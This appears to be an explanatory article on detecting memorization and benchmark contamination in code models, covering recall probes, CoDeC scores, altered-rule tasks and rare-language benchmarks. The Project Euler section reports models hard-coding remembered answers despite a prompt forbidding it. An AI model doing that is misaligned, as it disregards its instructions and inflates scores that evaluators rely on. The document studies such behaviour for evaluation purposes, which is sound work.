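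Even the first conclusion has another possible explanation. Newer bug reports may be harder to match to the right file, because their fixes may be in files that didn't exist when the model's training data was collected. The last two rows are even weaker comparisons, because RefactorBench's instructions average about 15 tokens, against 451 for the reports in SWE-bench Verified, and the C# tasks differ in both language and project.

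An evaluator who uses this test therefore needs a comparison set of similar age and style. Naming the right file for 67% of tasks is weaker evidence of recall if the model also does so for 50% of tasks from elsewhere.

### Asking for the rest of a known solution

The evaluator can also show the model part of a solution and ask for the rest. For their function-reproduction test, Liang and colleagues removed every function that the human fix changed from the faulty file, then gave the model the file and the bug report. The model had to write the missing functions without seeing the rest of the project. The researchers then measured what share of the five-token sequences in its code also appeared in the corrected functions.

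Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, at 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks. Its overlap was only 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and between 13.9% and 18.1% on the remaining three sets. These lower figures help show how much overlap to expect without memorization, since any two programs for the same job share some short runs of code. That baseline also depends on the programming language. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini overlapped more with the private C# solutions than with those of SWE-bench Verified, and it's unlikely that they had memorized a private set better than a public one.

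In the prefix-completion test, the model had to continue from the lines just before each passage that the fix changed. Liang and colleagues counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, with GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o at 17–18%.

This test covered only SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell how many matches would occur by chance. A changed passage can be a single line that most programmers would write the same way, and a fix with many passages gives the model more chances to match one. Running the test on tasks created after the training cutoff would have provided a baseline. Counting only passages of several lines would also make chance matches less likely.

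Models don't always attempt such tests. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, gave three models the first 35% of a question and asked for the rest. They usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation, although Gemini 3 Flash tried more often than the other two. An evaluator should record refusals separately from wrong continuations, because a refusal isn't evidence for or against memorization. Base models largely avoid this problem, since they continue whatever text they receive, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recovered whole tasks from them.

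### The Project Euler gradient

Evaluators can also, without mentioning memory to the model, compare how it behaves on material it has probably seen and on material it probably hasn't. Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, suits this well because each problem has a single numerical answer. People have discussed the early problems online for about two decades, and the later ones far less.

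In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) gave 992 of the first 1,000 problems to three inexpensive models: Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used two coding tools and two prompts, and tested eight combinations of model, tool and prompt. For each problem, the model had to write a Java method that calculated the answer. The prompt told it not to check its code and not to insert answers it already knew.

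The models often hard-coded a number anyway. Adikari and Herath compared 1,843 of these hard-coded answers with the published ones, and 92 matched. The match rate was 44.3% on problems 1 to 100 and 0.1% from problem 401 onward. All but one of the matches were at or below problem 345.

This gradient suggests that the model recalled the correct answers from memory. A method with a hard-coded answer calculates nothing, so the model must have produced the number while writing the code, and most of the answers are too long to guess. If the model had made up every number, it would have been wrong about as often on early problems as on late ones. Instead, the match rate was high where the answers are widely available online and almost zero where they are scarce.

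But the problems also get harder, and a model can work out some early answers before it writes anything. Problem 1 asks for the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, which takes three short sums. If the models could work out many early answers this way but hardly any late ones, the match rate would fall even if they had memorized nothing.

Correct answers of every kind, including those the code calculated, also became rarer as the problem numbers rose. In the better of its two runs, Gemini got 83 of the first 100 problems right, 25 of problems 301 to 400, and one of problems 401 to 500. So difficulty probably explains part of the gradient. I would be surprised if it explained all of it, since many of the first 100 problems need far more arithmetic than a model is likely to do before writing a method. The study doesn't measure the two effects separately, but comparing early and late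 problems of similar difficulty would help distinguish them.

Adikari and Herath withheld the text of eight problems to see how the models would handle missing input, but all eight are numbered above 795, where the models recalled almost nothing. Withholding the text of early problems would have been a stronger check, because a correct answer would almost certainly have come from memory.

The 44.3% also combines models with very different rates. GPT-5.4 mini's hard-coded answers matched in 15 of 16 cases under one prompt, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had no matches in three of its four combinations. Each combination ran only once. A remembered number is enough only because each Project Euler problem has one fixed answer. It wouldn't pass hidden tests that run the code on several inputs.

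### Repeated attempts and disguised projects

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions and without the project's code. Song expected a remembered fix to be the same every time and a constructed one to vary. On the two Django tasks that OpenAI had recovered from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the model wrote the same fix in all five sessions, in about five seconds and without first analysing the problem. On the Astropy task, it analysed the problem and wrote five different fixes. In separate runs with the project's code, the Django fixes always passed the tests and the Astropy fixes never did.

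Identical answers are weaker evidence of recall when the fix is short. Both Django fixes change only two lines. The description of the username task, as Gemini recited it, already contains the corrected pattern, so a model could give the same answer every time by copying that pattern from the prompt.

Song takes the Astropy result as a sign that contamination depends on the model version, since Opus 4.5 had recited material that Opus 4.6 apparently hadn't stored. That may be true, but both results could occur even if the versions don't differ, because Opus 4.5 recited the old code, and a model can remember the old code without knowing the fix.

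Chen, Yang and colleagues compared familiar and disguised versions of the same projects. Among other changes, they replaced names throughout, so an agent might see `LedgerSuite` where the original has `QuerySet`. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6% with the disguise. On 110 tasks from after the model's release, it was 17.3% with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't by itself make tasks much harder. However, 17.3% is only 19 tasks, so a proportionate fall would have been four or five tasks, and chance could hide a change of that size.

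### Memorization advantage

Djiré and colleagues estimate what they call memorization advantage, the gap between a model's performance on material it has seen and on similar material it hasn't. Outsiders usually don't know which material a model has seen, so the researchers make small changes to the input and measure how abruptly performance falls as the input moves away from the original.

They make five altered versions of each input, each further from the original than the last. If the input is a written request, another model paraphrases it. If it is code, they rename more and more variables. The model answers each version three times, and the researchers average its performance, scored by closeness to a reference answer. With P₀ as the average on the original and P₁ to P₅ as the averages on the altered versions, the sensitivity is the largest fall between neighbouring versions:

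sensitivity = max(P₀ − P₁, P₁ − P₂, …, P₄ − P₅)

Suppose one model's averages are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another's are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Both lose 0.5 in total, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.5 and the second only 0.1. Under the researchers' hypothesis, the first model's sudden fall suggests memorization, because the model did well only while the input stayed close to what it had stored.

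They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a large set of programming problems, far above the other models. This fits their report that its training data included APPS. But the data also included CodeContests, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder's score stood out only on APPS, so the method can miss material that a model has certainly seen.

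Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two benchmarks suspected of leakage. It was 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, against 0.5–0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalized from this material. They also suggest that a model that has seen an item very many times may tolerate small changes to it, so that its performance would fall only with larger changes than the ones they made. In that case, the test could show the least sign of leakage on the most heavily leaked benchmarks.

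High sensitivity can also be a false alarm. A model with a shaky grasp of a topic may solve the original task and fail a paraphrase without having memorized either, and the researchers list such knowledge gaps as an alternative cause. All eight models were more sensitive when writing tests for code (0.4–0.7) than on basic code generation (0.2–0.4), which looks more like a difference in difficulty than eight separate leaks. Automatic paraphrases can also drop a requirement, so someone should read a sample of them before interpreting a fall in score.

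### Token probabilities and checkpoints

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and the average logarithm of these probabilities measures how well the model predicts a passage. The evaluator can calculate this average without asking the model to write anything, so refusals don't affect it. But most companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities for text the user supplies, so the method is mainly available to people testing open models and to developers testing their own.

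A high probability alone is a poor sign of contamination, because simple or conventional text is easy to predict. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, get around this by comparing the model with itself. Their method, contamination detection via context (CoDeC), first measures the average log-probability of an item from the benchmark. It then places another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again. If Δ is the second value minus the first, the contamination score for N items is

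score = (number of items with Δ < 0) / N

On unfamiliar material, the extra item usually helps because it shows the model the benchmark's format, style and vocabulary. A model trained on the benchmark has already learned these, so the extra item adds little and can disturb the prediction of a memorized sequence. Δ is therefore more often negative. For example, if the extra item lowers the average log-probability for 85 of 100 tasks, the score is 85%.

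Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data, comparing datasets included in that data with ones published after the training cutoff. They report an AUC of 99.9%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Three older methods reached 75.7%, 78.5% and 89.6%. A hundred items were enough for a fairly stable score.

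They also tracked the scores through the training of OLMo 7B, an open model with public checkpoints. Before training, every dataset scored about 50%, since the extra item moved the probabilities up or down at random. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 477,000, scores for the training datasets rose sharply, while those for the unseen datasets settled near their final values. In a separate experiment, they trained four models further on one dataset at a time, and the score for that dataset always rose above 90%.

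A developer can use this to find out when a benchmark leaked. If its score jumps between two checkpoints, the developer can start by checking the data added between them. Comparing checkpoints also removes much of the uncertainty about the benchmark, because its style and variety stay the same across them.

Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating scores above 80% as a red flag. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their items were so varied that the extra item acted as noise. They advise comparing several models on the same dataset. A score of 55% for every model probably just means the items are varied, but a model that scores 55% when the others score 15% deserves a closer look.

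Even a very high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. A model trained on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. This sensitivity to similar questions is useful for checking whether a benchmark measures general ability, because practice on near-identical questions also inflates benchmark results. But CoDeC can't show whether the model holds the answer to a particular coding task, because it gives one score for the whole set and doesn't identify the stored items.

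### What a positive result permits

The meaning of a positive result depends on what the model reproduced. Naming the right file shows some knowledge of the project, and reciting the old code shows that the model has memorized part of it. To show that the model holds some of the answer, its output must include details of the fix or the hidden tests that the prompt doesn't imply.

A model that holds the answer may still not use it in the main test. The audits by OpenAI and by Chen, Yang and colleagues gave models task identifiers, and OpenAI also asked directly for remembered text. An agent taking SWE-bench Verified gets the bug report and the code, which may not trigger the same memory. Even an agent that remembers the fix may work out the solution from the code.

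Sometimes a model's reasoning during the test shows that it is recalling stored information. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django. OpenAI found this while examining 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved although they seemed almost impossible, in part because of defective tests. The model clearly drew on stored knowledge of the release notes, but not necessarily of the fix.

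An evaluator might estimate how much recall raised a score by comparing pass rates on tasks that a probe flagged and tasks it didn't. The difference is hard to interpret because short, simple fixes are easier both to recite and to construct.

### What a negative result permits

If a probe fails, the evaluator can report only that this probe recovered nothing with these prompts. The model may have refused, needed a different cue, or stored the solution in a form it can rebuild but not recite. OpenAI allowed GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task because later questions can recover what a single question misses.

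A secure test environment also does not rule out that the model already holds the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, stops agents from looking up the public fixes during the test. But the paper acknowledges that those fixes are older than the models it tested, so the models could have memorized them in training.

A negative result becomes more informative once the evaluator knows how often the probe works. Tasks from after the training cutoff show how often it raises a false alarm. Tasks that are known to be in the training data, which open models make possible, show how often it detects a stored answer. If it detects a share d of stored answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and p is the true share of tasks with stored answers, then the share it flags is

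flagged = d·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a probe detects 60% of stored answers (d), wrongly flags 5% of the other tasks (f), and flags 27 tasks out of 100. Then p, the share of tasks with stored answers, is (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 40%. Of the roughly 40 tasks with stored answers, the probe flagged about 24 and missed about 16. The other three flags are false alarms. The estimate depends on d and f being similar for the calibration tasks and the real ones, which is a strong assumption if the calibration tasks are more famous.

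This matters for developers who remove flagged tasks before reporting a score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 after screening three SWE-bench test sets for signs of memorization. In the example above, removing the 27 flagged tasks would lower the share of tasks with stored answers from 40% to about 22%. If the flagged tasks mostly had short fixes, removing them could also make the remaining set harder, so a lower score wouldn't by itself show how much the model had relied on memory.

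## Changing a familiar problem so that the remembered solution fails

A model may have memorized a solution to a problem without using it. An evaluator can test whether the model relies on the memorized solution by changing the problem so that the solution no longer works.

### Three ways to change a binary search

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. Suppose the original task is to return the number's position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing. For the list 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14 and the number 3, the correct answer is 1.

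The evaluator can reword the task without changing the answer, for example by describing a clerk who looks for file 3 on a shelf of numbered files. This version can detect a model that depends on the original wording, as in recitation, but it can't separate retrieval from construction because the remembered program still passes.

An altered rule makes the usual answer wrong. Suppose the list now puts all even numbers before all odd ones, with each group in rising order: 2, 8, 14, 3, 5, 11. The number 3 is at position 3. Ordinary binary search looks at 14, discards everything after it because 14 is greater than 3, and eventually returns −1.

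A single wrong −1 could come from another bug, so the evaluator should look at the whole pattern of answers. On this list the ordinary program finds 2, 8 and 14 but returns −1 for 3, 5 and 11. The evaluator can run the original reference implementation on the changed tests and check whether the model's program gives the same wrong answers. Running the reference implementation also exposes weak tests. If the hidden tests searched this list only for even numbers, the remembered program would pass all of them. A program that checks every element in turn would also pass, however the list is ordered, so the tests should limit how many elements the program may read. Binary search reads at most 20 elements in a list of a million.

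The third change restores the list's ordinary order but bans loops, the usual technique. The remembered program still returns the correct answer, 1, so the evaluator has to inspect the code for `for` and `while`, and for library calls such as Python's `bisect` that do the search.

| Version | List | Correct position of 3 | Sign of the remembered solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 1 | None, because it passes |
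| Altered order | 2, 8, 14, 3, 5, 11 | 3 | Output of −1 |
| No loops | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 1 | Output of 1 from code with a loop |

Passing a changed version doesn't prove that a model constructed its solution. A model can avoid loops by using recursion, where a function calls itself, but textbooks also include recursive binary search. When the list is in an altered order, the model can retrieve the whole search and construct only the comparison between two numbers. The evaluator also has to choose an altered rule that is rare in published code. Ordinary binary search fails on a rotated list such as 8, 11, 14, 2, 3, 5, but searching a rotated list is a common interview question.

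### Rewriting one step of the reference implementation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (earlier titled *Memorize or Generalize?*), automated the altered-rule method by having GPT-5 change one step of a task's reference implementation and then write a new prompt as close as possible to the old one. One original task asks for a number in binary, so that 8 becomes "1000", and the rewritten task asks for those digits in reverse, so that 8 becomes "0001". Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B passed the original task but failed the rewritten one. A program that returned "1000" would have solved the old problem, while one that returned "1" would have followed the new rule but dropped the leading zeros.

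The researchers rewrote all 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and all 1,140 in BigCodeBench, a harder set of Python tasks. GPT-5 checked each new prompt against its solution, the researchers ran the solutions on the new tests, and four experienced programmers reviewed every pair of original and rewritten tasks. The programmers judged 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs similar in difficulty. The remaining rewrites were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

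To score the models, they defined a Harmful Memorization Index (HMI). With A₀ as the pass rate on the original tasks and A₁ as the pass rate on the rewritten ones,

relative drop = max(0, 1 − A₁/A₀)

HMI = similarity × relative drop

The similarity score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's code for the new task matches the reference implementation of the old task. It is the average of the two programs' structural and textual similarity. For Qwen-2.5-32B on BigCodeBench, the pass rate fell from 44.0% to 27.0%, a relative drop of 0.387. Multiplying this drop by a similarity of about 0.30 gives an HMI of 0.114.

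| Qwen-2.5 Instruct model | MBPP+: original → rewritten | HMI | BigCodeBench: original → rewritten | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.7% → 45.5% | 0.060 | 22.8% → 9.6% | 0.144 |
| 7 billion | 68.5% → 62.7% | 0.024 | 38.0% → 19.7% | 0.130 |
| 14 billion | 70.4% → 67.5% | 0.011 | 39.0% → 24.6% | 0.084 |
| 32 billion | 75.1% → 77.3% | 0 | 44.0% → 27.0% | 0.114 |

The largest model adapted without any loss on the easier tasks, but on BigCodeBench even the two largest models' pass rates fell by more than a third. Four Llama models showed the same contrast, with an HMI below 0.01 on MBPP+ and around 0.09 on BigCodeBench.

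The effect also depended on the kind of change. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 48.8% when the rewrite changed a constraint, such as a bound or a step size. The pass rate rose from 72.1% to 80.9% when the rewrite reversed the logic, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 reword the original prompts without changing the tasks. On average, rewording caused no drop on MBPP+ and a relative drop of 5.4% on BigCodeBench, compared with 11.8% and 45.9% for the rewritten tasks, so new wording explains little of the loss. Differences in the tests might explain more of the loss on BigCodeBench, where the rewritten tasks needed new tests while the reworded tasks kept the old ones. For the rewritten MBPP+ tasks, the researchers reused the original test inputs.

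They then compared two ways of training a model further on part of BigCodeBench. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the reference implementations. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model when its program passes all the tests. On the held-out tasks, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's original pass rate from 25.9% to 27.6% and its HMI from 0.072 to 0.182. PPO raised them to 26.8% and 0.080. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

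Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can make models more brittle, but most of the increase in Llama's HMI comes from similarity, which rose from 0.19 to 0.41, while the relative drop rose only from 37% to 44%. If only the relative drop had changed, the HMI would have reached 0.085. A model trained on BigCodeBench's reference implementations will pick up their style, so its code will resemble them more whether or not it adapts to the new rule.

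A correct answer to a rewritten task should resemble the old solution, because only one step differs. Running each failed program on the original task's tests would be more informative than checking for resemblance, because a program that passes those tests has solved the old problem.

The index also multiplies averages over all the tasks, so the similar programs and the failures may belong to different tasks. A second version of the index avoids this by pairing similarity with failure on each task that the model originally solved. But some of those successes were lucky, so the model would fail some of these tasks on a second attempt even if they were unchanged. Running the original tasks again would show how many such failures to expect.

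### Banning techniques one at a time

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, automatically generated bans on programming techniques. GPT-4 solved a problem and then listed the techniques in its solution, such as a for loop or recursion. The researchers banned one at random and had GPT-4 solve the problem again, for up to five rounds. They applied this method, which they call denial prompting, to 199 of the easiest recent Codeforces problems and published the problems and bans as NeoCoder.

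GPT-4 passed 16.1% of the problems without any ban. With one ban, 11.6% of its programs passed, 75.4% obeyed the ban, and 8.1% did both. With three bans, 5.2% passed, 33.0% obeyed the bans, and 1.6% did both. With four or five bans, no program did both.

These results are weak evidence about recall, because GPT-4 failed most of the problems before any ban. Each added ban also gives a program one more way to break the rules. A model that breaks a ban may know no other method, or it may have failed to follow the instruction.

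Many of the bans target basic syntax rather than the idea behind a solution. In an example that *CreativityPrism* (2025) reprints, the first ban is on for loops, which a model can replace with while loops. The next ban, on if statements, makes the program awkward to write whether or not the model remembers a solution.

Human solutions also met the combined standard much less often as the bans accumulated. However, those solutions came from Codeforces, where the bans didn't apply, so they don't show how well people would do if they had to follow the bans.

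GPT-4 also labelled the techniques each program used. In a pilot, it found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer identified. A parser (a program that analyses the structure of code) would be more reliable for detecting clearly defined techniques such as loops.

*CreativeBench* (2026) chooses its bans more carefully. A language model ranks the techniques in a solution by importance and proposes six or seven cumulative constraints that should block them, with a hint for verifying each one. Its instructions tell it to keep the task solvable and avoid trivial workarounds. To confirm that a task is still solvable, an evaluator can write a program that obeys the ban and passes the tests.

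### Swapped names and one-based Python

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and placed a line before each that swapped the names of two built-in functions. After `len, print = print, len`, for instance, a program has to call `print(x)` to get the length of x. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it assigned to a corrected version.

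Every model favoured the wrong version every time. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the larger models favoured it more strongly. Chat models that had to choose between the two versions did little better. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10–18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%.

Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so familiar code drew the models to the wrong answer rather than the swap merely confusing them. The wrong version was real code from GitHub, so the models may have remembered that particular function. Or they may just have been used to the ordinary meanings of `len` and `print`.

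Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 kinds of task. For arithmetic, they changed the number base. In base 9, 5 + 6 is 12, so a model that answers 11 has given the usual base-10 sum. For programming, they used HumanEval with an invented language, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it counts list positions from 1.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 consistently did worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, they did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but a substantial gap remained in three of the four altered bases.

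Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the altered ones, which suggests that some of their skill transfers. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and Djiré and colleagues later concluded the same about memorization and generalization.

### What newer models do

Two years later, *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) repeated the two-choice version of the swap test. GPT-4o mini scored 1.65% and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80% when they answered directly. Prompting them to reason step by step raised these scores to 1.90% and 14.35%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set, so the swap test is probably too easy to reveal much about today's leading models.

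Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models a program in a small language similar to C and formal rules for what each symbol does, and the models had to work out the program's final state. In one version, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that + subtracted and − added. In another, letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. Both versions required the models to follow the supplied rules, but only the first version's rules contradicted the symbols' usual meanings.

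| Model | Short programs: usual / swapped / new symbols | Complex generated programs: usual / swapped / new symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 97% / 94% | 69% / 26% / 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% / 79% / 94% | 51% / 14% / 23% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% / 71% / 82% | 16% / 0% / 3% |

These three models did best on the short programs, where most of the others lost far more. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, fell from 93% to 21% with swapped operators but only to 72% with new symbols. This is good evidence that the operators' usual meanings interfere, because unfamiliar rules alone caused a much smaller loss.

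Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted to the new rule almost perfectly in short programs but not in complex ones. This may partly be because small slips add up. If a model reverts to the old meaning in one of every 200 steps, and the slips are independent, it will get through 90% of 20-step programs without a slip but only 39% of 190-step programs. A model that follows the new rule nearly all the time can therefore still score low on a long task.

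All these models are at least a year old, and they predicted what programs do instead of writing programs. The results show how such a test can work, but they don't measure how often the newest models fall back on a remembered solution when they write code.

### Ruling out other reasons for a lower score

The pass rate may be lower on the changed problem for reasons unrelated to memory. The changed version may be harder to implement, its prompt may be less clear, or the new rule may conflict with a convention the model follows in all its code.

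The evaluator should first check that the model understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues gave models a simpler task under the same rule, such as naming the next number in base 9. For the altered binary search, the evaluator could ask in a separate session whether 8 or 3 comes first in the new order. A model that answers 3 hasn't understood the rule, so its failure on the search is weak evidence that it relied on a remembered solution. Thimmaiah and colleagues had models match formal rules to descriptions in plain English, and most models scored close to 100%.

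Even when a model passes this check, its result can depend on how the prompt states the rule. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote their rules in two formal notations, and with swapped operators, QwQ 32B scored 71% on the short programs in one and 7% in the other. In *Code over Words* (2026), the larger of two Llama 3 models resisted altered game rules more than the smaller one when the rules were stated in words, but it benefited when they were stated as code. If a model fails with one clear statement of a rule and succeeds with another, the evaluator shouldn't conclude from the failure that the model can't adapt its remembered solution.

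The amount of reasoning also matters. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models reasoned too little on questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, and that more checking helped. The evaluator should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both versions and, if possible, repeat the comparison at a higher setting.

The evaluator can compare how hard the two versions are to implement by measuring solution length and how long programmers take. The altered binary search needs only a new comparison, while banning a technique may require a different program. Each version needs its own group of programmers so that nobody carries a solution from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers rated difficulty, but timing programmers would have tested those ratings.

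It may be impossible to make the changed problem exactly as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit, while sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Testing both at least avoids relying on a change in one direction. Wu and colleagues also suspect that people, like models, may do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is short, but can adapt given enough time. The evaluator should therefore record both how long the programmers take and whether they eventually succeed.

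Some changes add text or code whose mere presence could distract a model. The swap experiment inserts a line before each function, so a useful control would insert `len, print = len, print`, which changes nothing. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) included a similar control with dead code (code that has no effect), but acknowledges that this control accounts for only part of the effect of inserting lines.

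Coding habits are harder to control for. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models obeyed more than 99% of constraints that matched their usual coding patterns, but that compliance dropped sharply when constraints conflicted with those patterns. This can happen on a problem the model has never seen, because the habit may be as general as how to style a web page. The paper also suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". An evaluator could therefore run a second test that replaces the loop ban with a request for a recursive function. If the model passes only that version, it could write a recursive solution but had trouble with the ban.

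The most useful control is to change unfamiliar problems in the same way. The evaluator could write new tasks that process a list in rising order, then switch those to the even-first order too. If the pass rate falls as much on the new tasks as on binary search, the order itself is probably the cause. A clearly larger fall on binary search suggests that the model is relying on the remembered solution. Chen, Yang and colleagues used this design when they disguised both SWE-bench Verified projects and tasks that date from after the model's release.

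The two sets of problems should have similar pass rates before the change, because a set that starts at 15% can't fall by 30 points, however badly the new rule affects it.

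## Moving a known problem into an unfamiliar programming language

An evaluator can also ask for the same problem to be solved in a different programming language. The algorithm stays the same, but the model can't answer by reproducing a published Python solution. Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of problems in Python and 40% in a language with almost no published code. The evaluator would attribute the 55-point drop to the lack of code to recall.

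The Python run also confirms that the model has some way to solve each problem it passes. But this interpretation of the drop assumes that correct code is about as hard to write in both languages, which is far from true in some of the best-known experiments.

### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

Brainfuck is a language from 1993 with only eight commands, each a single symbol. A program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell.

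| Symbols | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` and `.` | Read one character into the current cell or print the cell as a character |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands in between until the current cell is 0 |

In Python, `a = a + b` adds b to a. If a is in the first cell, b is in the second and the pointer is on the first, the Brainfuck version is `>[-<+>]<`. The pointer moves to b, and each pass through the loop takes 1 from b and adds 1 to a. If a is 5 and b is 7, the loop runs seven times and leaves 12 in the first cell.

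A complete program also has to read and print the numbers. Brainfuck reads the digit 5 as its character code, 53, and the digit 7 as 55. Adding those gives 108, which prints as the letter l. The program therefore has to convert characters into numbers and back, and it needs several cells for any number above 255. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) lists the sum of two integers among its easiest problems, and the tests for that problem include −50 + −25 and 999 + 1.

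### EsoLang-Bench

Their benchmark has 80 problems in four groups of 20, from easy ones, such as reversing a string, to classic algorithms, such as finding the longest rising subsequence of a list. A program has to pass all six tests to count as correct. Besides Brainfuck, the models had to write in four other rare languages:

- Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and the computer reads them in any of four directions.
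- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything out of functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like the scripts of plays.

Sharma and Chopra tested five models. The prompt contained documentation for the language and, in one condition, three worked examples. In another condition, the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. The table gives the best score any model reached and the number of GitHub projects tagged with the language in May 2026.

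| Language | Tagged projects | Best score, single answer | Best score with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | – |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed only one in each. In the rare languages, the models solved only problems from the easy group. Giving the models eight attempts instead of one hardly helped. GPT-5.4's chance of solving a Befunge-98 problem at least once rose from 5.0% to 8.8%.

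Even these low scores may slightly overstate the models' ability. In the revision condition, the model saw the inputs and expected outputs of the same six tests used to grade it. According to the paper's appendix, the three worked examples also came from the 80 problems, although the main text says they revealed no solutions. A model could therefore have scored 3.8% by copying the examples.

That makes the zeros on Whitespace puzzling. The examples for Whitespace solved three of the 80 problems, yet no model got those three right. A model could copy a program without having seen Whitespace code in training, so scarce training data can't fully explain the result. Sharma and Chopra report that the models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, and that the interpreter rejected it, although they also describe visible characters as having no effect in the language. Even with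 an interpreter that ignored visible text, these programs might have failed, because the spaces between English words would still count as instructions.

### Rare languages and hard languages

One objection is that the drop from 100% could come mostly from implementation difficulty, since these languages are hard for anyone. A Python programmer who knows how to add two integers would still need a lot of time and care to do it in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra partly agree. They attribute the benchmark's difficulty to scarce training data and deliberately exotic languages, and call the second more important.

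In an appendix, however, they argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. AI systems have solved Olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, so they don't generally score in the single digits on hard problems. Models also do well in Rust and other ordinary languages that are less common than Python. On another task, recognizing convex functions, accuracy falls gradually as the functions become more nested, whereas in the rare languages it drops to zero beyond the easy problems. To show that the tasks are possible, one of the two researchers wrote working solutions to most of them in all five languages, using only the documentation and an interpreter.

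I don't find this reply very convincing. It shows that models can handle hard ideas, but the ideas in Brainfuck are simple, and the difficulty lies in writing a long program without losing track of the pointer. The researcher who wrote the solutions could also test and correct them, while a model giving a single answer could not. Sharma and Chopra report no human baseline. A fairer comparison would give programmers who don't know the language the same documentation and number of attempts as the models.

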